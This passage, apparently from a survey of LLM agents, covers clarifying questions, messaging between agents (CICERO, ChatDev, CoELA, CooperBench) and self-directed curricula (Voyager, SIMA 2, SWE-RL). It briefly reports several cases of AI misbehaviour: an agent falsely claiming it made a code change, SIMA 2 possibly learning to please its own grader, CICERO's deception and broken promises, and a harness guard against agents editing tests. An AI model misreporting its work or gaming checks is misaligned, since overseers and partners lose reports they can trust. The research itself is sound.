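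Reporting more numbers may also distract the agent from its task. Across all the benchmarks, the average success rate was 28.6% with one figure, 27.8% when the agent also kept it in the history, and 27.0% with the two separate figures. Those gaps are small, but in the runs that only the new method failed, Matsnev often found that the agent deliberated at length about the request and then chose an action hastily. The confidence figures were also consistently too high, which is a reason for caution about any method that uses a model's stated probabilities in a formula.

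### Do agents ask without encouragement?

In most experiments, agents rarely ask, even when they are missing information they badly need. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a vaguer summary, often without its code snippets and error messages. The study compared agents given the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus access to a simulated user who had the full issue. The simulated user answered only from that issue and the locations of the files to change, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

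Given only a summary of an issue and no instructions about asking, all the models started work without asking questions. When the prompt required them to ask, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because real vague issues tend to contain more technical detail than these summaries, and real users may be less cooperative.

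In a separate experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask. The neutral prompt told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt told it that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

| Model | Neutral: vague issue | Neutral: full issue | Strong: vague issue | Strong: full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
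| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything but made DeepSeek ask about almost nothing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it was about as good as Sonnet 4 at solving fully described issues. Skill at a task doesn't guarantee that a model will notice when the description is incomplete, and a prompt that works for one model may have the opposite effect on another.

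Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly gave a direct answer when asked the question itself. The models were even less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved documents.

Agents that spend a long time on research also tend to act without asking. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the vaguer versions to three agents that search the web and write long reports. On the vaguest questions, the agent built on GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and the other two did so at most 2% of the time. One question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question no longer mentioned tonsillectomy, the answer shifted towards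 bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

On average, the vaguest questions lowered the agents' scores by 26% to 65%. Some of that drop was unavoidable because Wen and colleagues graded each answer against details that the agent never received. But the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user would see a well-sourced report with little sign that it answered a different question. Stating an assumption and proceeding didn't reliably help. Reports that stated one usually lost more quality than reports that gave no sign the agent had noticed missing details, possibly because the agents noticed only the worst gaps.

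Newer models ask somewhat more often. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. In its information-finding tasks, where users often leave requirements unstated, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model asked in more than 5%. In everyday use, how often an agent asks also depends on its harness and the kind of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it.

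Guessing may well be better than asking when a mistake is easy to see and undo. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models on a shared task and found that people seldom asked about an ambiguous reference. They usually acted on an assumption and sorted out any confusion later, while the models sometimes asked straight away.

But success rates can hide guessing. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), four models attempted 28 tasks in which it was unclear which item on a website the user meant. They chose the right item in 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, at least two plausible readings still called for different items when the agent chose. It had received a clarifying answer in only three. Either the agents were lucky or the intended item was often the obvious guess, and a user with less typical wishes would have fared worse.

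### Which questions are worth asking?

Simply telling agents to ask more leads to poor questions. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone assistants that can look through a user's history, separates details that the agent could find there from those that only the user knows. By default, the best agent asked about 44% of the details that only the user knew. Adding a phase for questions raised that share and the success rate, but also led to more unnecessary questions.

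Exploring first helps an agent ask useful questions. In the software experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code and then asked about four questions per issue, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, usually straight away, and got only slightly more information. It also sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting the bug wouldn't know.

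When writing software, an agent can also check in advance whether a user's answer would matter. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that writes programs under different possible answers to a question and runs them. The agent considers asking the question only if the programs behave differently, since otherwise the answer wouldn't change the result. This resembles the value-of-information rule, but compares the programs' behaviour instead of estimated utilities. With all four coding agents tested, the method was the best of those compared at asking necessary questions while avoiding needless ones.

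Training can teach a model to ask useful questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch another agent handle simulated customer-service requests and step in with questions. Its reward for asking question Q and getting answer A was

R = log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)

averaged over the words of G*, the customer's true goal, where x is the conversation so far. The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal more probable to the model, and zero if the model didn't ask. During training, the simulated customer gave information only in reply to specific questions. A more helpful customer would have rewarded the model for vague ones.

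In one comparison, an agent that asked no questions completed 15.4% of tasks. With an untrained questioner, it asked 4.2 questions per task and its success rate was slightly lower, at 14.9%. After the questioner was trained, it asked only 1.3 questions per task and success rose to 17.8%. Rewarding questions that another model judged to be good lowered success to 13.2%, so a well-phrased question isn't necessarily informative. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. In a separate test, an agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked questions about 86% of the vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time.

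The value of even a good question depends on the user's reply and what the agent does with it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies users who leave out part of their goal because they have false beliefs about the agent's situation. For example, someone might tell a banking assistant to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from a nearly empty current account.

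In one study, models received a user's stated goals and intended plan, and had to list everything the user really wanted. None of the models asked a question first, but the prompt called for a list and didn't invite questions. When a later prompt told them to ask, the effect depended on the model and the kind of problem. With one wording of that prompt, Gemma 4 got the full list right for 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13% without questions, while Qwen 3.5 fell from 52% to 37% on problems about planetary rovers.

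After asking, the models more often added goals that the user didn't have. Another language model played the user, and some of its replies also contained false information. *PersonaCUABench* had the same problem on a smaller scale. In that benchmark, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task, and the agents' scores averaged 0.14 in those cases, compared with 0.29 in the others. Real people also misspeak and change their minds. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) builds both into its simulated users and gives them limited patience, so each question uses up part of a fixed budget.

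## How do messages between agents change what each one plans?

A message from another agent, like a user's answer to a question, may change what the receiving agent does next. If agent i sends message m to agent j, agent j chooses its next action from

π_j(a | h_j, m, g) instead of π_j(a | h_j, g)

If the two give every action the same probability, the message made no difference to what agent j does next, however clear it was.

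Some messages serve a shared task. Two robots tidying a kitchen might tell each other which cupboards they have checked, but their goal is a tidy kitchen, and they could achieve it without communicating. In a negotiation or a lesson, the goal is to affect the listener. A negotiator wants the other side to agree to something, and a teacher wants a student to be able to do something new. An agent with this kind of goal has to start planning from what it wants the listener to do or know.

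### CICERO: moves first, then words

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all move at once. One player's unit can support another's, so players need each other's help, but no promise is binding.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes CICERO, which Meta built in 2022. One part of CICERO planned moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote the messages. An *intent* connected the two parts. It was a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it was addressing. CICERO's half was the move it planned to make that turn. For the other half, CICERO picked whichever of the other player's reasonably likely moves would help CICERO most. The language model then wrote a message to fit the intent. If the intent was for CICERO to enter Bulgaria with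 Austria's support, the message might ask Austria for that support.

CICERO's language model learned to write messages that fit its planned moves by training on about 40,000 human games with conversations. Another model had labelled each message with the moves it seemed to imply. Experts rated messages written for 126 game situations and found that 93% fitted CICERO's plan, compared with 83% when the language model saw the board but not the planned moves.

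Influence also ran the other way, because CICERO recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. To predict another player's move, it combined what people tend to do after such a conversation with what would benefit that player. If everyone else's moves are held fixed, the prediction is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability, learned from human games, that a player makes move a given the conversation so far, and Q(a) is the value of that move to the player. The number λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habits.

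Suppose England promises to withdraw a fleet, people who write such messages withdraw 80% of the time, and λ is 1. If attacking and withdrawing are worth the same to England, the prediction stays at 80%. If attacking is worth 3 more, the weights become 0.8 for withdrawing and 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0 for attacking, so the predicted chance of withdrawal falls to 17%. CICERO therefore relied less on a promise when the sender would gain by breaking it, and didn't need to decide whether the message was a lie.

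Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which CICERO, playing France, had offered to end a fight with England.

| England's reply | CICERO's response |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet pulls back | Predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, pulls its fleet back, and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it doesn't trust France | Predicts a 90% chance of an attack, attacks Edinburgh with its fleet, and keeps its armies on the coast |
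| Agrees, but only if France moves its units out of Kiel and Holland | Pulls its fleet back, but keeps its armies on the coast because leaving would make it too vulnerable |

CICERO's messages were largely honest, since they reflected the move it was planning when it wrote them. But its plan could change before the turn ended, so it could break a promise it had made sincerely. A filter also blocked messages that would hurt CICERO's position, such as those that revealed a planned attack to its target.

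In 40 online games against 82 people, CICERO's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. However, its messages may not explain much of this lead. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran another two dozen games and found that CICERO consistently outplayed people through strategy but had limited ability to persuade and deceive. Its planner also covered only moves for the current turn. It couldn't account for how a message might affect an alliance several turns later, or plan to ask a question to get useful information.

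### ChatDev: a chain of paired conversations

The agents in *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) have no conflicting interests. They are copies of one model, ChatGPT-3.5, given different roles in an imaginary software company, including chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. Together they turn a short description into a program in five subtasks: designing it, writing the code, completing the code, reviewing it and testing it.

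Only two agents talk in each subtask: an *instructor*, who gives directions, and an *assistant*, who responds with solutions. They stop after two revisions that leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The next phase receives their solution but not their conversation, which keeps the prompts short but loses any reasons given only in the conversation.

During the review, the reviewer instructs the programmer. For example, if the programmer has written a board game with only a placeholder for the function that detects a winner, the reviewer points out that the function is missing. In response to this feedback, the programmer writes the function, and the reviewer then reads the new version. Missing functions like this made up about 35% of the issues reviewers raised. The programmer can also ask for details before answering, such as the exact name of a library it needs. In the testing subtask,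 the feedback starts with the error messages from running the program, which the tester passes on.

About 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system that used about a third as much text. But Qian and colleagues had no tests for whether the programs did what the user asked. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatDev got 33% right on a different set of programming tasks.

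Stopping the chain early shows what each conversation added. Before the review, 74% of programs ran, rising to 81% after it and 88% after testing. But the share of programs without placeholders fell from 62.5% to 57.5% during the review, so the overall quality score barely changed at that step.

The agents' roles seemed to matter more. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from the prompts, only 58% of programs ran. But the roles included useful instructions, such as telling the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces and the reviewer to look carefully for bugs. A single agent could have been given the same instructions. The agents also had no private information to exchange, so ChatDev is weak evidence that a task like this needs more than one agent.

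### CoELA: when a message takes up a turn

Two robots in a house have private information because each sees only what is nearby. *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents CoELA, which was built for this situation. (Wang and colleagues' survey calls it CO-LLM.) Two agents, Alice and Bob, must find objects in a simulated home and put them in the right place. In one of the two test environments, sending a message takes one time step, like any other action.

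Each agent has five modules. *Perception* turns camera images into a map of objects. *Memory* stores the map, the progress of the task, information about the agent's partner, and recent actions and messages. The *communication* module, a language model, drafts the best message it can. The *planning* module, also a language model, receives a list of possible actions and chooses one. *Execution* is ordinary software that turns the choice into movements.

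The planner's list of actions includes the drafted message, so the planner can compare sending it with, say, opening a particular cupboard. In one run, Alice had asked for updates and Bob had just found a plate. It was the last object they needed, so he picked it up without sending a message.

In another run, Bob's container was already full when he found an object in the living room that he and Alice needed. He reported it to Alice and asked her to come. Alice couldn't have chosen to pick it up before then, because her list of actions included only objects in her memory. The message didn't change her goal, but it added the object to her memory and a new action to her list, and she went to the living room and picked it up.

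Whether a message like this is worth a turn depends on what Alice would have done without it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that she would have searched other rooms first and wasted 12 steps. The message then saves three steps on average and takes one to send, so Bob should send it. If she was already on her way to the living room, the message wastes a step. CoELA doesn't do this calculation, and its planner sometimes makes the wrong choice. In one case, Alice told Bob to put an object into his container while he was already doing so.

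Zhang and colleagues also gave a conventional planner, which used no language model, three kinds of fixed message. They show how different reports change a listener's plan:

| What the message reports | What the listener updates | What the listener then does |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, such as having put a cake on the table | Its list of finished subgoals | Drops that subgoal |
| Intent, such as going to put a fork in the dishwasher | Its record of what its partner is doing | Chooses a different subgoal |
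| Belief, such as a cupboard being empty | Where it expects to find things | Searches somewhere else |

On ten household tasks, one conventional planner needed 111 steps on average, two needed 75, and two CoELA agents running on GPT-4 needed 57. But turning off messages between the two CoELA agents did not significantly reduce performance, so most of the benefit must have come from having a second agent and a better planner. Messages were more useful when the partner was human. In a study with eight people, teams were slower without messages, and people rated their trust in CoELA at 4.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 with messages.

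### Two programmers who each know half the job

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested communication between agents that each hold part of the information. Each of the 652 tasks is to add two features to existing software. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code. Two agents each receive the description of one feature and work on separate copies of the code. They can't see each other's copy, but they can send messages at any time. The harness then merges the two versions and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions.

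The table shows how many tasks they completed.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

The paper gives the loss from working in pairs as 30%, 41% and about 50% in different places. Based on the counts above, the loss is 46% across all five models.

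Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps, yet turning them off made no significant difference to success. Messages did reduce conflicts when the two versions were merged. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. But this doesn't show that early planning prevents conflicts, since the agents that planned early may have been doing better in general.

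Khatua and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed the values their code should use. The two versions merged cleanly, but the result failed its tests. The prompt may have contributed, because most of its coordination advice is about line numbers and merge conflicts.

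In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If each feature had the same independent chance of success, the rates for three and four agents would be about 57% and 47%. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

### Which tasks benefit from a team?

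Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. *Independent* agents exchange no messages, and their answers are simply joined at the end. In a *centralized* team, the agents report to an orchestrator. *Decentralized* agents all message one another, and *hybrid* teams combine an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. Every setup had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

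The last two columns below show the change in average score relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Independent agents | Best team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% (centralized) |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% | +9% (decentralized) |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% (decentralized) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% (hybrid) |

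The independent column helps separate the effect of messages from the effect of having more agents. In financial analysis, most of the gain came without messages, probably because agents could look into different sources at the same time. On web tasks, a team needed messages just to match a single agent. The independent teams were at a disadvantage, though, because nothing compared their answers before combining them.

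In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. All of them could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Teams also did 2% to 15% worse at fixing software issues, although that test had only 20 issues.

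Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results, which suggests that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent scores above about 45%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the office tasks are an exception and the model explains little more than a third of the variation. The model was better at choosing between designs, and correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

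### Four ways for communication to fail

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs by pairs of agents and attributed 26% of them to a breakdown in communication itself, which included not sending important information. In one run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer, so both continued with assumptions that might not match. Cemri and colleagues, who studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, describe a similar case in which an agent operating a phone withheld information that another agent needed.

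The most common cause, at 42%, was that agents didn't use the information they received. In one example, an agent said it would insert a block of code at a specific place, and its partner received the message but worked as if that code wouldn't exist. Sending more messages wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the information was already in the partner's history. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that models learn to distrust claims they can't check. That distrust makes sense when a user might be misleading them, but not when a partner is working out of sight.

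In the remaining 32%, agents broke commitments. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged code.

The same run also shows the fourth failure, **believing a false report**, because the partner relied on the missing check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another case, where agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents committed to a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

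An agent could better avoid the second and fourth failures by including evidence in its messages, such as the lines it has changed, so that its partner has something to check. Adjusting how much it trusts its partners isn't enough, because it would inherit their mistakes if it believed everything and duplicate their work if it believed nothing. Successful pairs in CooperBench sometimes did something close to sharing evidence without being told to. They confirmed who would do what, divided files by line number, or offered a choice between two complete plans.

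An orchestrator that checks the work may also stop errors from spreading. Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralized ones, where amplification is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Percentages from failed runs can't show how much each problem lowers the success rate, since agents may ignore messages or break promises in successful runs too. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies such failures in more detail but has the same limitation, because it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer.

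### One agent or several?

The main argument for a single agent is that it keeps everything it has learned in one history. A team has to condense that information into messages, which loses some of it. This loss matters most when each step depends on the last, as in crafting. Several agents make more sense when parts of the job can be done separately, or when another agent needs to check the work from a fresh point of view, as Anthropic's evaluator does.

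These experiments are most useful to a developer who could give the whole job to one agent, because the single agent in both CooperBench and Kim and colleagues' study had access to all the information. Sometimes no single agent can have that access. Alice can't see into Bob's room, and no player in Diplomacy would let a rival read all their messages. The agents then have to communicate, and it helps little in practice to know that a single agent with all the information would do better.

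Success rates also don't measure time, and a team working in parallel may finish sooner. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, each agent processed the least text when there were about eight agents. But the total amount of text kept rising as more agents joined, and less text per agent doesn't mean that eight agents build a better application than one.

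The models in CooperBench and in Kim and colleagues' study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may work together better. A stronger model may also need a second agent less, as Anthropic found with its evaluator.

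## How does an agent choose its own goals when it is meant to learn?

An agent can work backwards from an iron pickaxe to the logs it needs, but not from an instruction like "discover as many things as possible", because no particular state satisfies it and almost any action might count as a step towards it. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave a ReAct agent an instruction of this kind in Minecraft. In three runs, the agent collected four, four and two kinds of item, including dirt, sand and bamboo.

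A learning agent therefore needs a rule for choosing what to practise next. The sequence of practice tasks that results is its *curriculum*.

### Novelty and learning progress

*Novelty* is how different something is from what the agent has already seen or done. An agent that seeks novelty picks tasks it has never completed. Many of those tasks are impossible, and they stay novel because the agent can never complete them.

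*Learning progress* is the recent change in the agent's chance of succeeding at a task. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, used it to choose among tasks in Minecraft, each of which was to obtain one item. Their agent was a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning and had no language model, but the rule doesn't depend on the kind of agent. Suppose an agent has three tasks to choose from:

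| Task | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a log | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Mine a diamond | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

The agent would choose the diamond if it selected goals by novelty, since it has never obtained one, but the pickaxe if it selected them by learning progress. It has nothing left to learn about collecting logs, and it learns little from its attempts at the diamond because they all end the same way.

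A simpler rule, practising whichever task has a middling success rate, would also pick the pickaxe here, but Kanitscheider and colleagues explain why it can fail. Jungle planks are available only in a jungle. If the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, its success rate can never rise above 20%, even once it has learned the task perfectly. The simpler rule might keep choosing jungle planks forever, whereas an agent guided by learning progress moves on because its progress on that task falls to zero.

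Measuring learning progress takes some care. If the two measurements are too close together, the difference between them is mostly luck, and if they are too far apart, they miss recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues keep two running averages for each task. The first, p_fast, follows recent results, and the second, p_slow, smooths the first and so lags behind it. Learning progress is then

LP = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

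The function f magnifies differences between low success rates, because the aim was to learn many tasks rather than perfect a few. If the slow average for the pickaxe is 20% and the fast one is 50%, LP is 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21. A rise from 65% to 95% is also 30 points but gives an LP of only 0.05.

The absolute value makes a fall in performance count as much as a rise, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting. When Kanitscheider and colleagues counted only rises, the agent went through cycles in which it got better at finding saplings, spent more time on the surface, and forgot how to obtain things underground until the curriculum returned to those tasks.

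Learning progress has a blind spot, which is that a task the agent has never completed scores zero even if it is within reach. The researchers therefore added a bonus for picking up items regardless of the current task, which is a way of rewarding novelty. They counted an item as learned once the agent could obtain it at least 5% of the time:

| How the agent practised | Items learned, out of 107 |
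|---|---|
| Random tasks | 17 |
| Random tasks, bonus for any item | 43 |
| Random tasks, bonus only for items not yet learned reliably | About 70 |
| Tasks chosen by learning progress, same bonus | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the bonus, at least when Kanitscheider and colleagues added the parts in this order. The bonus helps the agent succeed at a task for the first time, and learning progress then directs practice to that task. Each figure comes from a single run, because a run took three weeks on 32 processors, though the researchers report that results varied little between runs.

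### When there are too many goals to measure

An agent can keep averages for each task when there are 107 items, but if its goals are sentences, it may have far too many to practise each one repeatedly. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *MAGELLAN*, using a text world called Little-Zoo. Their agent, built on a small language model, had 25,000 goals, each combining an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a set of available objects. About 80% were impossible, for example because there was no water to grow the plants that the other steps depended on. Only about 25 were achievable goals of the hardest kind, growing a carnivore.

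MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the language model to predict, from the text of a goal, whether the agent will achieve it. Learning progress is the difference between the predictor's current estimate and an older version's estimate. Because the predictor uses the goal's text, one success also changes its estimates for similar goals, including goals the agent has never tried.

In 500,000 practice episodes, the MAGELLAN agent learned to achieve every category of goal at least 90% of the time. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. A third agent learned faster than MAGELLAN, but people had sorted the goals into groups for it and put all the impossible ones in their own group. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalizing from such a small model and neatly structured environment.

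### How Voyager sets itself a task

Voyager, released in May 2023, uses neither measure. It asks GPT-4 to choose each task, relying on what the model already knows about Minecraft.

The curriculum prompt gives the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. It describes what the agent is carrying and wearing, its health and hunger, the time of day, the landscape, and the blocks and creatures nearby. It also lists the agent's completed and failed tasks. GPT-3.5 supplies some background as questions and answers, such as which animals live in a sparse jungle. The harness adds some of this information gradually, to keep the early tasks basic. For instance, it leaves out nearby creatures until the agent has completed five tasks, and hunger until it has completed 15.

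Under the prompt's rules, the next task should be new and interesting but not too hard, and GPT-4 should repeat a task only when the agent needs more materials. GPT-4 must also avoid tasks that involve building, placing, planting or trading, because Voyager can't see the screen and would have trouble confirming that they had worked. The limits of the success check therefore restrict what the agent tries to learn.

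In Voyager, GPT-4 reasons about the agent's situation and names one task in a short phrase. If the agent is carrying nothing, for example, GPT-4 may propose getting a log. Wang, Xie and colleagues compare this to a search for novelty. The lists of completed and failed tasks also give GPT-4 a rough indication of what the agent can do, but Voyager doesn't repeat tasks often enough to measure learning progress.

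Next, GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. The program can call ready-made functions for actions such as mining and crafting, along with programs from the agent's skill library. The harness runs it in the game and returns three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Example | How GPT-4 can respond |
|---|---|---|
| From the environment | The agent needs two more planks to make sticks | Get the planks first |
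| Execution errors | There is no item called an "acacia axe" | Make a wooden axe instead |
| Self-verification | The agent has the materials for a pickaxe but hasn't made one | Make it at a crafting table |

For self-verification, a separate call to GPT-4 reads the task and the agent's current state, decides whether the task is done, and suggests what to do if it isn't. GPT-4 then rewrites the program using all the feedback.

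When the result passes self-verification, the harness saves the program in the skill library, adds the task to the completed list, and requests a new task. If four versions of the program fail, the harness adds the task to the failed list and moves on to another task. GPT-4 can propose the failed task again later, perhaps when the agent has better tools.

### A task-completion goal inside a learning goal

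Voyager pursues each task it sets itself as a task-completion goal. If G is the learning goal and H is the record of past tasks, the agent chooses a task g and then acts on it:

g ~ π(g | H, G), then aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

The inner goal, such as making a stone shovel, has a definite result and a stopping rule. The outer goal has neither, and in the experiments each run ended after a fixed number of prompts.

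The outer goal also changes how the agent treats the inner one. Voyager can reasonably give up on making a stone shovel after four tries, because it may learn more from something else, but a user who had asked for the shovel would be annoyed. The coding prompt also includes an instruction for GPT-4 to make its functions general enough to reuse, which would be unnecessary work if the agent only needed one shovel.

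### How much did Voyager discover?

Voyager obtained an average of 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of writing and running code, with 58, 63 and 67 items in its three runs. Its average was 3.3 times that of the next best agent, AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals and found 11, 22 and 25 items. Reflexion found five in every run.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. The other agents weren't designed for Minecraft, and AutoGPT had no self-verification, so it treated a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error. Counting distinct items is also a crude measure of learning, since dirt counts as much as a diamond.

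In one test of what each part of Voyager contributed, Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-4's curriculum with random choices from 101 items that Voyager had obtained before. The agent then discovered only about four items, 93% fewer than with the curriculum. All the tasks on the list were possible, so the problem must have been their order. An agent that tries to make a diamond sword before it has a pickaxe will waste its four attempts at the task.

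A handwritten curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but the comparison was a poor test because the curriculum's ten steps led towards mining one diamond, while the score counted how many different things the agent found.

Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%. Without it, Voyager wrote four versions of the program for every task, even if the first one worked. At that rate, it could attempt only 40 tasks in 160 iterations, so some of the drop probably came from unnecessary iterations rather than from mistaking failures for successes. The agent also needed to be good at carrying out the tasks. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs and GPT-4 still chose the tasks, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items.

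### Impossible tasks and human help

The curriculum sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in that version of the game. GPT-4 made similar mistakes in its programs, where it tended to use cobblestone as fuel. The four-round limit kept an impossible task from using up the whole run, but Voyager could not distinguish it from a task that was merely too hard for now.

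Self-verification was sometimes wrong too. Spiders in Minecraft drop string when they die, but GPT-4 sometimes didn't recognize the string as evidence that the agent had killed one. An error like this leads the agent to make some extra attempts and can leave a task it has mastered on the failed list. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

People also took over parts of Voyager's loop so that it could build things it couldn't see. A person acting as the *critic* explained what was wrong with a half-finished structure, and GPT-4 revised the program. A person acting as the *curriculum* divided a building project into smaller steps for the agent to complete one at a time. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a doorway to another part of the game. These demonstrations came without success rates, but they show that a person can replace either the part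 that chooses tasks or the part that judges the results.

### SIMA 2 trains on its own attempts

Voyager learned without any change to GPT-4's weights, but many newer agents use their practice to train the model.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. A Gemini model called the *task setter* proposes a task that looks achievable from the agent's current position. The agent, also built on Gemini, attempts it. A third Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The researchers then train the agent on its scored attempts. The task setter can use past scores to propose more practice on weak skills.

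The researchers tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. In the first test, people supplied a fixed list of tasks. The agent initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them, but after several rounds of training it scored above 50 on every task, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. However, the scores came from the same Gemini-based grader that had supplied the training rewards, so the agent may partly have learned to do what this grader scores highly.

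The second test is more convincing. The task setter chose the practice tasks, and afterwards people told the agent what to do to advance through the game. The agent built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. During practice it had also learned to use ASKA's unusual crafting menu after the task setter concentrated on that skill. Still, neither test shows how much the agent gained from well-chosen tasks rather than from more practice in the game.

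In a further experiment, the agent practised in realistic city scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. It then improved on most of the tasks in natural scenes where it hadn't practised, such as walking to a red mushroom.

### Software agents that write their own bugs

Software agents can use tests to check their practice. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two roles. In the first role, the model explores a working program and introduces a bug. The harness accepts the bug only if tests that used to pass now fail. In the second role, the model tries to repair the program. The harness restores the original test files before checking the repair, so the model can't pass by editing them.

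The reward for introducing a bug depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The bug is invalid | −1 |
| Every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds | −0.8 |
| Some attempts succeed | 1 − 1.8s |

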